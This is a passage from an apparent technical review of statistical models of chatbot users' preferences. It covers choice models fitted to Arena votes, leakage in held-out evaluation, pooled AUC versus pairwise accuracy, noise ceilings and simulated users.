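The unit is also partly a convention. *The Missing Coefficients* separates a person's weights from a "temperature", which measures how randomly they choose, and shows that choices depend only on the weights divided by the temperature. If one user's fitted weights are twice another's, the first user may care twice as much about everything or may choose more consistently, and we can't tell which from pairwise choices. The paper fixes the unit by making the weights non-negative and requiring them to add up to one. Fitted weights of 0.8 and 1.2 then become 0.4 and 0.6, with a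 temperature of 0.5. The ratio between the weights stays the same, so we can still say, for example, that a table is worth half as much to this user as good formatting, but we can't compare how strongly different users care.

### A choice model for Arena votes

Fradkin and colleagues fitted a detailed version of this formula to 115,396 Arena votes and kept 12,921 for testing. They used it to simulate model routers that take account of the user's tastes. In their model, utility is the sum of five parts:

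- thirteen response features: length, four counts of formatting (numbered lists, bulleted lists, headings and bold passages), readability, and indicators for tables, emoji, links, positive tone, negative tone, assertive wording and tentative wording
- a penalty for inaccuracy, based on a language model's score from 0 to 10
- a constant for each of 105 chatbots, covering lasting differences that the other parts miss
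- three attributes of the chatbot, namely its benchmark score, how much text it can take in, and whether it reasons at length before answering, which enter only through differences between users and prompts
- a small bonus for appearing on the right

The context consists of three scores for each prompt. The researchers embedded the prompts and used partial least squares to find the directions in the embedding that best predicted how winning answers differed from losing ones. This leaves out differences between prompts that are unrelated to what users choose. The first score is high for prompts where the winning answers are long and heavily formatted. When the researchers repeated the procedure on two random halves of the data, the two versions of this score had a correlation of 0.98.

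Users' tastes are also part of the context, but they are unobserved. In the model, each user's weight on a feature is the average weight, plus an adjustment for the prompt, plus a personal deviation drawn from a normal distribution. Economists call this a *random-coefficients model*. The researchers estimate the spread of that distribution, not each user's deviation. They compute the probability of a vote by averaging over 256 sets of tastes that a user might have.

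Even one vote per person can reveal how much tastes vary, because disagreement about one feature weakens the average effect of others. Suppose half of users value a table at +1 logit and half at −1, and everyone values a longer answer at +1. When neither answer has a table, 73% choose the longer one. When only the longer answer has a table, 88% of those who like tables choose it, but only 50% of those who dislike them do, for an average of 69%. A model that gave everyone the average table weight of zero would predict 73% in both cases. Rejections also help reveal the spread, since people who dislike tables often reject both answers when both have one. Fradkin and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated datasets and found that it recovered spreads above 0.25 logits to within 5% on average, but its estimates of smaller spreads were unreliable.

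"Both bad" serves as the *outside option*, the choice to take neither answer. With V for the utility of an option before random error, the chance of picking answer A for a given set of tastes is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_both bad))

Even with this reference point, the researchers can't tell whether a voter rejected an answer because it was worse than usual or because the voter's standards were higher, since only the difference between the answer and the threshold matters. They also can't estimate a separate threshold for each prompt, because each prompt has just one vote. Instead, they let the threshold depend on the three prompt scores but not on the user, so the model doesn't account for some users being generally harder to please.

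### Turning the estimates into probabilities

The table converts some of the estimates into probabilities for an average prompt. The win rate is the chance that a user with average tastes picks an answer with the feature over an otherwise identical one without it, given that they don't reject both. For length and bold text, "with the feature" means having one standard deviation more of it. The last column gives the share of users whose personal weight on the feature is negative, calculated from the mean and spread of the bell curve.

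| Feature | Mean weight (logits) | Spread across users | Win rate | Users who prefer less or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 60% | 9% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 54% | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 52% | 46% |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | 51% | 41% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 49% | 52% |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 0.30 | 48% | 63% |

Users disagree widely about tables, which the average weight doesn't show. A user one spread above the mean has a weight of 0.94 and picks the answer with a table 72% of the time. A user one spread below has a weight of −0.62 and picks it 35% of the time. A *pooled model*, which has one set of weights for everyone, would predict close to 54% for both. For length, over 90% of users prefer longer answers and differ mainly in how strongly they prefer them.

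Accuracy has the largest effect, mostly at the bottom of the scale. For a typical user, a score of 7 lowers an answer's utility by 0.29 logits relative to a perfect score, and a score of 3 lowers it by 1.3. The user would therefore choose the perfect answer over the one scored 7 only 57% of the time, but would choose the one scored 7 over the one scored 3 in 73% of cases. Voters may not notice small errors, or may not care about them. The judge also makes mistakes. A second language model put answers into the same band (low, middle or high) as the judge 81% of the time, but agreed on only 46% of the answers that the judge had put in the middle.

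The grid B lets the weights on answer features vary with the prompt. When the second prompt score is one standard deviation higher, the weight on length rises by 0.26 logits, from 0.39 to 0.65, and the longer answer's win rate rises from 60% to 66%. A similar increase in the first prompt score multiplies the penalty for inaccuracy by 0.58, so a perfectly accurate answer's win rate against one scored 7 for accuracy falls from 57% to 54%.

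If the three prompt scores are uncorrelated, the weight on length varies about as much between prompts (a spread of roughly 0.31 logits) as between users (0.30). The weight on tables varies much less between prompts (about 0.26) than between users (0.78). A developer who knows only the prompt can therefore learn a good deal about how long an answer should be, but much less about whether to include a table. Three scores can't capture everything about a prompt, so some of the apparent variation between users may come from differences between prompts.

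### Comparison with the overall vote shares

The model's log-likelihood on the test votes is −11,844. This is log loss summed over the votes, with the sign reversed, so values closer to zero are better. For comparison, the simplest forecast, which ignores the prompt and both answers and always predicts the overall vote shares, would score about −13,000. Those shares are about 42% for the left answer, 43% for the right and 15% for "both bad", with each tie counted as half a vote for each answer.

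| Forecast | Test log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall vote shares | about −13,000 | 36% |
| A constant for each chatbot | about −12,700 | 37% |
| Adding response features and judged accuracy, with the same weights for everyone | about −12,050 | 39% |
| Full model, with prompt interactions and varying tastes | −11,844 | 40% |

The typical probability, a geometric mean, rises by only about four percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom. More than half of the improvement comes from measuring the answers, about a quarter from knowing which chatbots wrote them, and less than a fifth from the prompt interactions and varying tastes together.

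Two features of the test limit these gains. Ties make up 17% of votes, and because each counts as half a vote for each answer, even a perfect forecast gives a tie a probability of no more than 50%. The model also includes the share of users who dislike tables (42%) but not whether a given voter is one of them, so the spread in tastes helps mainly by making its forecasts less overconfident. Knowing a user's tastes could improve the forecasts much more than the last row suggests.

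### Caoui's demand model

Caoui had earlier fitted a similar model to votes from the same two Arena releases. The two studies differ most in how they treat accuracy. Caoui used each chatbot's benchmark results to represent correctness instead of scoring individual answers. Fradkin and colleagues found that only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy lies between chatbots, with the rest between answers from the same chatbot. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Caoui estimated that ten more benchmark points raise utility by 0.34 logits, compared with 0.12 in the later study. One likely reason for the gap is that Caoui's benchmark estimate also includes the effect of the answers' accuracy.

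The two models agree closely on some matters of style. Caoui's estimates imply that 40% of users prefer no table and 47% prefer no emoji, compared with 42% and 46% in the later study. Because the studies use many of the same votes, this agreement shows that the results don't depend much on the details of the model, but it isn't an independent replication. The models disagree more about length. Caoui's estimates imply that 26% of users prefer shorter answers, compared with 9% in the later study. Part of this gap may arise because Caoui standardised the number of tokens, while Fradkin and colleagues used its logarithm, which gives an increase from 3,000 to 4,000 tokens much less weight than one from 100 to 1,100.

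Caoui also finds a smaller weight on length when the model ignores disagreement between users. The weight was 0.09 logits with one set of weights for everyone, 0.49 once tastes could vary, and 0.69 with prompt interactions. Some of that increase probably comes from removing the blurring described above, in which opposite tastes pull the pooled weights towards zero.

Caoui's prompt interactions are easier to interpret because the study groups them by topic. Tables raise utility most in requests for information and practical guidance, and can lower it in writing tasks. Complex wording raises utility for mathematics and code but lowers it for most practical guidance. Preferences for a chatbot's capabilities vary more between prompts than between people, while preferences for formatting, readability and tone vary more between people. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev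 and Vitorino, 2025) applied the same kind of model to whether the chatbot refuses the request, a feature that neither of the other two studies included.

Caoui then estimated that better chatbots raised the benefit to users by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025. The percentage depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the lower estimate, average utility rises from 4.60 to 6.35 logits, with the "both bad" option set to zero. If zero were one logit lower, the same 1.75-logit gain would be a 31% increase. Caoui converts the gain to $37 a month by assuming that 4.60 logits correspond to the $98 a month that users reported in a survey. The votes contain no prices, so they can't be used to check that conversion.

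### Assumptions that the votes can test

An analyst can test many parts of these models by changing them and checking whether predictions on held-out votes improve. Fradkin and colleagues did this for the weight users put on accuracy. Their main model assumes that no weight is negative, and it implies that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy. A version without that assumption fitted equally well and implied that 10% of users slightly prefer less accurate answers. A third version, with three types of user, fitted better than either. In that version, 35% of users have a weight near zero, 48% have about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% have more than five times the average. The votes support the claim that users differ widely in how much they value accuracy, but not the 16% figure.

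The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a single utility, so a chatbot's results against others determine how often it should beat any particular rival. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for related chatbots. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their contests with a clear winner, while their records against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Utility gaps between versions of the same model had 1.37 times the expected effect on votes, enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

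The multiplier for versions depends on how the analyst treats ties. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and including every tie lowers the multiplier to 1.21. The other two multipliers hardly change.

Varying tastes could produce this pattern. Two versions of a chatbot tend to format answers alike, so a voter's feelings about tables affect both equally, and the vote depends on quality. That is the 73% case in the earlier example, while a contest between differently formatted answers is the 69% case. Bakshi and colleagues mention this explanation, but people may instead compare similar answers more carefully, and Arena's votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. When a developer picks among several drafts from one chatbot, the drafts are near-copies, so an estimator trained on pairs from different chatbots may be underconfident about them. Bakshi and colleagues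 offer this possible underconfidence only as a hypothesis, because they studied scores for whole chatbots and not for single answers.

Both Arena choice models also assume that the random errors in a voter's valuations of the two answers are uncorrelated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a closely related model with bell-curve errors, no amount of pairwise data can reveal such correlations, and it recommends asking people to choose the best of three answers. Researchers could therefore test the assumption on a dataset such as Community Alignment, where people choose among four answers, but not on Arena's pairwise votes.

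### Assumptions that the votes cannot test

Some assumptions concern people or events that the data don't record. For example, both models assume that voters have the same tastes whichever answers they saw, which is wrong if people are more likely to vote when they like an answer.

The models also assume that a user's tastes are unrelated to what they ask, after accounting for the prompt scores. Users write their own prompts, so this could easily be wrong. If programmers dislike emoji in every setting, their personal taste could appear in the model as an effect of coding tasks. Arena has too few votes from the same person on different kinds of task to check this. Fradkin and colleagues also assume that tastes for different features are independent, so someone who likes tables is no more likely than anyone else to like bold text.

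Another problem is that voters' threshold for a satisfactory answer may change over time. In Caoui's data, "both bad" votes fell from 18.8% of English-language votes in the 2024 release to 11.4% in the 2025 release, and only four of the 103 chatbots appear in both. Comparing older and newer chatbots therefore relies heavily on the "both bad" option having the same value in both years. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters became harder to please during 2023 and 2024. If that continued, a model with a fixed threshold underrates the newer chatbots. Caoui reports similar results with a threshold that varies over time, but with so few chatbots in common, it is hard to tell from the votes whether answers improved or standards changed.

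It is possible to predict people's choices perfectly without knowing why they made them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models judges who have limited attention and fall back on habits, such as favouring a familiar format. Choices made from habit can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and without further assumptions no set of comparisons can distinguish them from considered preferences. An estimator that has learned the habit will predict the next vote well but may recommend answers that the same people would reject if they read them closely.

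Personalisation depends most on the assumption that tastes last, because an estimator can learn a user's taste from past choices only to the extent that it persists. Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as if it came from a different person, so the spread of 0.78 for tables could mean that some people always want tables and others never do, or that most people want them on some days and not on others.

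## Testing the estimator on data it has not seen

The data an analyst holds out determine what a test measures. Fitting an estimator to people's earlier choices and testing it on their later ones shows whether tastes last. Holding out all the data from some people or some chatbots shows whether the estimator works for new ones. An estimator can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Four ways to split the data

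Suppose a rail company has recorded its users' choices between chatbot answers for a year. It has four main options.

| Held-out data | Question the test answers | What the estimator can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Some conversations from every user | Do the tastes it has learned for a person carry over to a new request? | The person's other choices |
| Every conversation from some users | How well will it work for people who join tomorrow? | Other people's choices, plus anything the new users provide |
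| Each user's latest conversations | Will it keep working as people and their requests change? | Earlier choices only |
| Every answer from some chatbots | Can it score a chatbot before anyone has judged it? | Choices between other chatbots' answers |

If an estimator has only an identity number for each user, it has no basis for predicting different tastes for two new users who are not in its training data. *Interaction Concordance Index* (Pahikkala, Numminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on average, such an estimator does no better than chance at predicting how new users differ. The paper studies predictions about pairs of things, such as how strongly a drug binds to its target, and the same mathematics covers how much a user values an answer. To do better than chance, the estimator needs a profile of the new user or some of that user's own choices.

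In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) combined two of these splits on PRISM. They divided the participants into ten groups and learned shared weights from nine of them. For each participant in the tenth group, they predicted the ratings in one conversation with personal weights fitted to that participant's other conversations. In a stricter version, they fitted the personal weights only to earlier conversations, because a deployed chatbot can't use a person's future choices to predict what they want now.

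Time matters most for people whose judgments are unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people in several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They fitted a model to each person's choices in one session and tested it on later sessions. In three of the four tests, the error rate for the least stable participants rose with the number of questions since training.

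An estimator with a constant for each chatbot, like the one Fradkin and colleagues fitted to Arena votes, has no constant for a new chatbot and must score its answers from their features alone. The constant also can't help choose between drafts from one chatbot, because it is the same for every draft. Chen and colleagues fitted weights to PRISM's opening turns, where the answers came from different chatbots, and applied them to later turns, where participants rated two answers from the same chatbot. The weights predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, only slightly better than guessing.

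### How leakage inflates results

Leakage occurs when information about the held-out choices reaches the fitting process, so the test overstates how well the estimator will do on new data. It often comes from pairs from the same conversation. In Community Alignment, for example, each pick produces three pairs with the same winner. If an analyst puts a random 20% of pairs in the test set, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains at least one of the other two pairs from a given test pair's pick. A flexible model can then memorise the winning text and score it highly again without learning anything that helps with a new request.

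PRISM's ratings can leak in other ways. If A beats B and B beats C in the training pairs, A must beat C in the test set. Each conversation continues from the top-rated answer, so the text of the second turn contains the winning answer from the first.

This kind of leakage favours complex models over simple ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a trained model can memorise which answer wins for a given prompt, while an untrained baseline gains nothing from the leakage.

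Accuracy can look much higher when the test data share pairs with the training data. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal states to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported an accuracy of 84.5%, but its test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. When Kirin kept all rows from each pair in either the training set or the test set, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

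The remedy is to split the data by a unit such as a user, a conversation or a prompt, never by row. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning units with a hash, a fixed rule that turns an identifier into a number. The hash keeps each unit in the same set when the dataset grows, while a random shuffle can move units between the training and test sets. A simple model may perform almost as well on held-out conversations as on its training data. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, the full model had an AUC of 0.625 on its training data and 0.621 on held-out conversations.

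Splitting by conversation doesn't help if every pair contains the same unintended clue. Eldagla and colleagues found such a clue in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method of learning personal weights. The code stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The brackets identified the rejected answer in both training and test pairs, and accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. When both answers had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model the method started from.

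The order of the replies can also reveal which one was preferred. One of Kirin's models reads both replies together, and in the first version of the paper, it was always tested with the preferred reply first. In that order, the model picks the preferred reply in 94.9% of pairs, but when the order is reversed, it picks it in only 19.2%, because it usually favours whichever reply comes first. Averaging its scores over both orders gives an accuracy of 64.7%. An estimator that scores each reply separately avoids this problem.

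### Scaling and tuning on training data only

Decisions made before the final fit can also leak information from the test data. For example, the mean and standard deviation used to standardise answer length should come from the training data, although with thousands of answers, including the test data would barely change either number. The risk is much greater when a feature depends on people's choices. Fradkin and colleagues' prompt scores reflect how winning answers differ from losing ones, so if test votes helped define them, the scores would contain information about those votes.

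*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how to prevent this. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to memories about them and one without. A language model then read some of the choices and proposed features that might explain them, such as how relevant the memories were. The researchers held out a fifth of the participants at a time and repeated every step, from proposing features to scaling and tuning, on the rest.

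Tuning can inflate results even when the features are sound. Suppose an analyst tries 25 settings, each of which would correctly predict 60% of new choices, and reports the best result on 400 test pairs. If the settings' errors are independent, the best result will average about 65% by luck. Real settings tend to make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the analyst should still choose between them on separate validation data and use the test data once. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing the random starting weights moved validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while changing the strength of the penalties moved it by about 0.1. They therefore started every run from the same weights to avoid choosing the luckiest start.

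### Why pooled AUC and pairwise accuracy can disagree

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to each of 500 prompts, and users say whether each answer satisfied them. Half of the prompts are easy, and users are satisfied with 85% of the answers to them. The other half are hard, and users are satisfied with only 25% of those answers.

| Prompts | Satisfying answers | Unsatisfying answers |
|---|---|---|
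| Easy | 425 | 75 |
| Hard | 125 | 375 |

A score that ignores the answers might give 1 to every answer to an easy prompt and 0 to every answer to a hard one. We find its pooled AUC by comparing each of the 550 satisfying answers with each of the 450 unsatisfying ones, which makes 247,500 comparisons. The satisfying answer scores higher in 159,375 of them and lower in 9,375. The other 78,750 are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUC is (159,375 + 39,375) / 247,500, or 0.80. But two answers to the same prompt always get the same score, so pairwise accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

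Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If λ is the share of comparisons in which both answers belong to the same prompt, then

Pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within prompts) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between prompts)

A score that depends only on the prompt has an AUC of exactly 0.5 within prompts. In a dataset with many prompts, λ is tiny, so the pooled AUC barely reflects performance within prompts. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests whether a language model's certainty predicts correct answers, and on average 99.05% of its comparisons involve different questions. One measure of certainty had a pooled AUC of 0.799, close to its AUC of 0.801 between questions, although its AUC within questions was 0.583.

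This can mislead researchers. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses the first few tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether it will solve a problem. The method's AUC was 0.849 pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a score based only on task difficulty had a pooled AUC of 0.945. These studies predict correctness, not satisfaction, but pooled AUC is calculated the same way for both.

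The two measures can therefore give different results for the value of context. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* predicts how users react to an answer. A model with only the topic, the user's intent and the position in the conversation had a held-out AUC of 0.592, compared with 0.551 for a model with only response features. Context is more useful by AUC, but context alone cannot predict which of two answers to the same prompt a user will prefer, because it is the same for both.

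Pooled AUC still suits a developer who wants to find dissatisfied users, because a hard prompt is a good reason to expect dissatisfaction. The developer should compare the estimator with a score based only on the prompt. In the example above, an estimator that uses the answers and has a pooled AUC of 0.80 is no better by that measure than one that doesn't use them. A developer who wants to choose between drafts should use pairwise accuracy.

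### The noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy that any estimator could reach, given that people don't always repeat their own choices.

Suppose a person compares the same two answers on many occasions and picks their usual favourite with probability q, which is at least 0.5. The best possible estimator always predicts the favourite, so it is right with probability q. The person repeats a choice by picking the favourite twice or the other answer twice. If the two occasions are independent, the probability of a repeat is

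r = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

An analyst usually knows only the average repeat rate over many pairs, a, but the ceiling also depends on how the inconsistency is spread among them. If a is 70% and every pair is equally uncertain, q is (1 + √0.4) / 2 for all of them, and the ceiling is 82%. If people instead always repeat their choice on 40% of pairs and choose at random on the other 60%, they still repeat 40% + 30% = 70% of choices, but the ceiling is only 70%.

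The ceiling can't be lower than a, because q − r equals (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is never negative when q is between 0.5 and 1. It can't be higher than (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, because the curve of q against r bends downwards, so spreading the inconsistency unevenly can only reduce the average of q.

| Average repeat rate | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% |
| 70% | 70–82% |
| 80% | 80–89% |
| 90% | 90–95% |

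If people remember their first choice and repeat it, the repeat rate and the estimated ceiling will both be too high. If their tastes change between the two occasions, the rate will understate how predictable they are at any one time.

The formula also assumes that the estimator can treat each person separately. If half of users always pick A and the other half always pick B, everyone repeats every choice, but a model that pools all users can predict at most 50% of their choices.

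### How often people repeat their judgments

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a rare direct measurement of how consistently people choose between chatbot answers. Ten participants returned after three days and compared the same answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), which implies a ceiling on prediction accuracy between 68% and 80%. They repeated 73.9% of the choices in which they had first rated one answer "much better" and 58.6% of those in which they had rated it "slightly better".

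With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

The researchers tested their estimator only on strong preferences, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 choices. The repeat rate for strong preferences suggests an accuracy ceiling of 74–85%, so the estimator may already be close to the limit. Strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, so 72.8% isn't comparable with results from datasets that include weak preferences.

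The same person's ratings of near-identical exchanges can also vary. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated such exchanges more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 cases (19.9%). The median participant's rate was 56.4%, so a smaller group of consistent participants with many repeats must pull the overall figure well below that. One participant rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

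These figures can't be used in the formula, because ratings can change without affecting the order of the answers. Someone who rates everything 20 points lower on a bad day still prefers the same answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to 16–19 of 24 repeated pairs, depending on the kind of similarity, and never changed a score by more than one point.

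Keswani and colleagues have far more data on repeated choices, though not about chatbots. In their kidney study, 404 people judged six cases twice in each of three to five sessions. On average, 6–20% of responses differed from the one the person gave most often for that case, with more differing in harder cases. This suggests a ceiling of about 80–94% and a repeat rate of roughly 68–89%. Both ranges are slightly too high, because chance inflates the share of the most common response. People may also be more consistent when comparing patients on eight listed facts than when comparing two pages of prose.

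Agreement between average preferences is weak evidence of how accurately an estimator could, at best, predict individual choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its votes into random halves and estimated the average preferences in each. The reliability of these averages was 0.966–0.975, where 1 is perfect. With enough votes, averages can be this stable even if individual choices are close to random.

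### Simulated users in PRISM-X

Researchers often test personalised chatbots on simulated users, which are language models told to judge as a particular person would. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested how well this works. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. One version ranked the four chatbots after reading the participant's conversations with them, and the other ranked them after holding its own conversations.

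For comparison, the first row of the table shows how well each person's own ratings matched their ranking. The table also includes Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of chatbots that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts tau to the share in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Source of the ranking | Same top chatbot as the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
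|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | about 79% |
| Simulated user, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | about 61% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | about 56% |
| Guessing | 25% | 0 | 50% |

The 68.8% is a baseline, not a true noise ceiling. People gave the ratings and rankings close together, so memory may have made them more consistent, but rating and ranking are different tasks, which may have made them less consistent. The 32.3% comes from a harsh test, because the simulated user judged different conversations from the ones the person had. The 40.1% doesn't involve that mismatch, yet it is still almost 29 points below the baseline. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

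The simulated users were much better at predicting averages. Estimates of the four chatbots' strengths from simulated rankings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with estimates from people's rankings. But a correlation across only four chatbots is weak evidence, and the version that read people's conversations reversed the top two. A developer who claims to predict individual tastes needs to test that claim on real people.

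### Controls for a claim of personalisation

An estimator that uses information about users can outperform one that doesn't, even if it hasn't learned their personal tastes. It may have learned something that everyone likes, or the test may be too small to give a reliable comparison. Five controls help rule out these explanations.

1. Use a strong pooled baseline. In Chen and colleagues' tests on PRISM, the largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model gained 1.11. Against a weak baseline, a personalised model can get credit for patterns that everyone shares.
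2. Try another user's weights. Eldagla and colleagues score each person's held-out pairs with weights fitted to that person, to a randomly chosen other person, and to everyone. If a person's own weights do no better than a stranger's, they contain no useful information about that person. They should also beat the pooled weights, since a stranger's weights may be very noisy.
3. Scramble the profiles. Comparing results with and without profiles, as in *UXBench Pro* (2026), shows whether adding a profile helps. Giving people each other's profiles shows whether it has to be the right one. Chen and colleagues reassigned participants' stated priorities at random 1,000 times to see whether the correct matches explained their ratings any better.
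4. Plant a signal. If an estimator finds no personal tastes, the analyst should add artificial ones to the data and check that it can find them, as Eldagla and colleagues did with PRISM. Recovering a strong planted taste doesn't prove that the estimator would notice a weak real one.
5. Compute intervals over users. Suppose an estimator predicts 60% of choices for 100 users with 50 pairs each. Treating all 5,000 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. If the true accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is 2.4.

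An analyst can compute such an interval by drawing users at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs from each user drawn, recalculating the gain, and repeating this many times. Chen and colleagues did this without refitting the estimator each time, so their intervals account for the choice of test users but not for uncertainty in the fitted weights. They also calculated accuracy for each user before averaging, which keeps the most active users from dominating the result.

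When several people have judged the same answers, as in Community Alignment, the analyst can use a more direct test based on Pahikkala and colleagues' index. The analyst finds two users who disagreed about which of two answers, A or B, was better, then checks whether the estimator's score for A minus its score for B is larger for the user who chose A. A pooled model gives both users the same difference, so it scores exactly 50% on this test, however well it predicts the average choice.

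## Adding features of the task and the conversation

A user who welcomes a long answer to a legal question may want a single line when asking for a train time. Analysts therefore often include features of the task and conversation in a satisfaction model, such as the request's topic and length, the number of earlier messages and how the user reacted to them. Some systems also record how long users take to reply, where they move the mouse or where they look. How a developer can use each feature depends on when it becomes available.

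| Feature | When it is available | Can it help choose between two drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, intent and length of the prompt | When the user sends the prompt | Only if it changes the weight on a response feature |
| Turn position and the user's earlier reactions | Before the next answer | Only if it changes the weight on a response feature |
| Similarity between a draft and earlier answers | Once the draft exists | Yes, because it differs between drafts |
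| Reading time, scrolling and gaze | After the user sees the answer | No, it comes too late |
| The next message and the total number of turns | After the user replies or leaves | No, it comes too late |

Topic and turn position are the same for both responses, so they cancel in the comparison unless they enter through interaction terms. They can still help predict whether the user will be satisfied. Similarity to earlier answers doesn't cancel because it can differ between the two responses. For example, if a chatbot has already explained the refund form twice, a draft that explains it again is more similar to the earlier answers than a draft that gives a phone number. Earlier messages also contain information about the user, which may be why a written profile helps most when there is no prior dialogue.

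### Predicting what the user writes next

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* tests how well the task and the answer predict a user's next message. Its data come from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people chose to share publicly. The outcome is not a choice between two answers. If the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, a language model gave the message one of three labels:

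- **Accepting:** the user carries on without questioning the answer.
- **Checking:** the user asks for a source, an explanation of the grounds or confirmation.
- **Challenging:** the user says the answer is wrong or proposes an alternative.

Of 368,644 such messages, 71.3% were accepting and 28.7% were checking or challenging. These labels are only a rough guide to satisfaction, because a user who notices a mistake and works around it counts as accepting, and the data leave out anyone who stopped replying. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of answers from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o. The older model is unlikely to have satisfied people more. Users may have asked the newer one harder questions or expected more of it.

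The researchers fitted six models and kept each conversation within a single fold. The AUC in the table is an average over the three labels, each compared with the other two.

| Inputs | Held-out AUC | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Response features | 0.551 | 0.788 |
| Topic, intent and turn position | 0.592 | 0.779 |
| Topic, intent, position and response features | 0.603 | 0.775 |
| Topic, intent, position and which chatbot answered | 0.605 | 0.774 |
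| All of the above | 0.615 | 0.771 |
| All of the above, plus answer length and truncation flags | 0.621 | 0.769 |

Topic and intent come from the first message of the conversation, so both are available before the chatbot answers. Intent records whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing a feeling or view. The truncation flags mark text that was too long for the labelling model, and they seem to include one for the user's reply. A forecast is made before the user replies and can't use the length of that reply, so 0.615 is the safer figure for a forecast.

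The response features are eleven yes-or-no measures, such as whether the answer contains a link, hedges, or refuses the request. None of them records whether the answer is correct, so their low AUC shows only that these surface cues predict satisfaction poorly. The quality of the answer could still matter as much as the topic, or more.

In practice, a company might be able to have a second model check only 1,000 of every 10,000 answers before users see them, to catch those that users would question. Picking at random would catch about 287. If the AUCs apply to this task and the scores of questioned and accepted answers follow bell curves of equal width, picking the highest scores would catch about 355 with response features alone, 415 with topic, intent and position, and 460 with all the features. That is a useful gain for choosing which answers to check, but users would still accept more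 than half of those selected. The typical probability that the model assigns to what the user actually did rises only from 45.5% to 46.3%.

None of the six models uses the user's reaction to the previous answer, which may be the most informative feature. Users questioned an answer 25.5 percentage points more often if they had questioned the one before, after adjustment for topic and other features. That gap alone would give an AUC of about 0.63 in conversations with an earlier exchange. Most of the pattern comes from differences between conversations, since about three quarters of the extra repetition of challenges remained when the researchers shuffled the order of messages within each conversation. Developers can still use the previous reaction to predict challenges, whatever the cause.

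### The course of a whole conversation

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) measures how conversations unfold while ignoring their wording. Its method, TRACE, turns each message into an embedding and calculates the distances between the embeddings. These distances show how much the chatbot repeats itself, how far it strays from the user's stated goal and how abruptly the subject changes. TRACE also uses the number of turns, the time each side takes and the gaps between turns.

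Crowdworkers held about 2,100 conversations with an assistant and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Gooding and Grefenstette trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the ratings. They held out one user at a time and checked whether the model gave the higher-rated conversation in each pair the higher score. The test covered 76 users and 5,423 pairs.

| Inputs | Pairwise accuracy, averaged over users |
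|---|---|
| Interaction patterns (TRACE) | 68.20% |
| A language model reading the transcript | 70.04% |
| Both | 80.17% |

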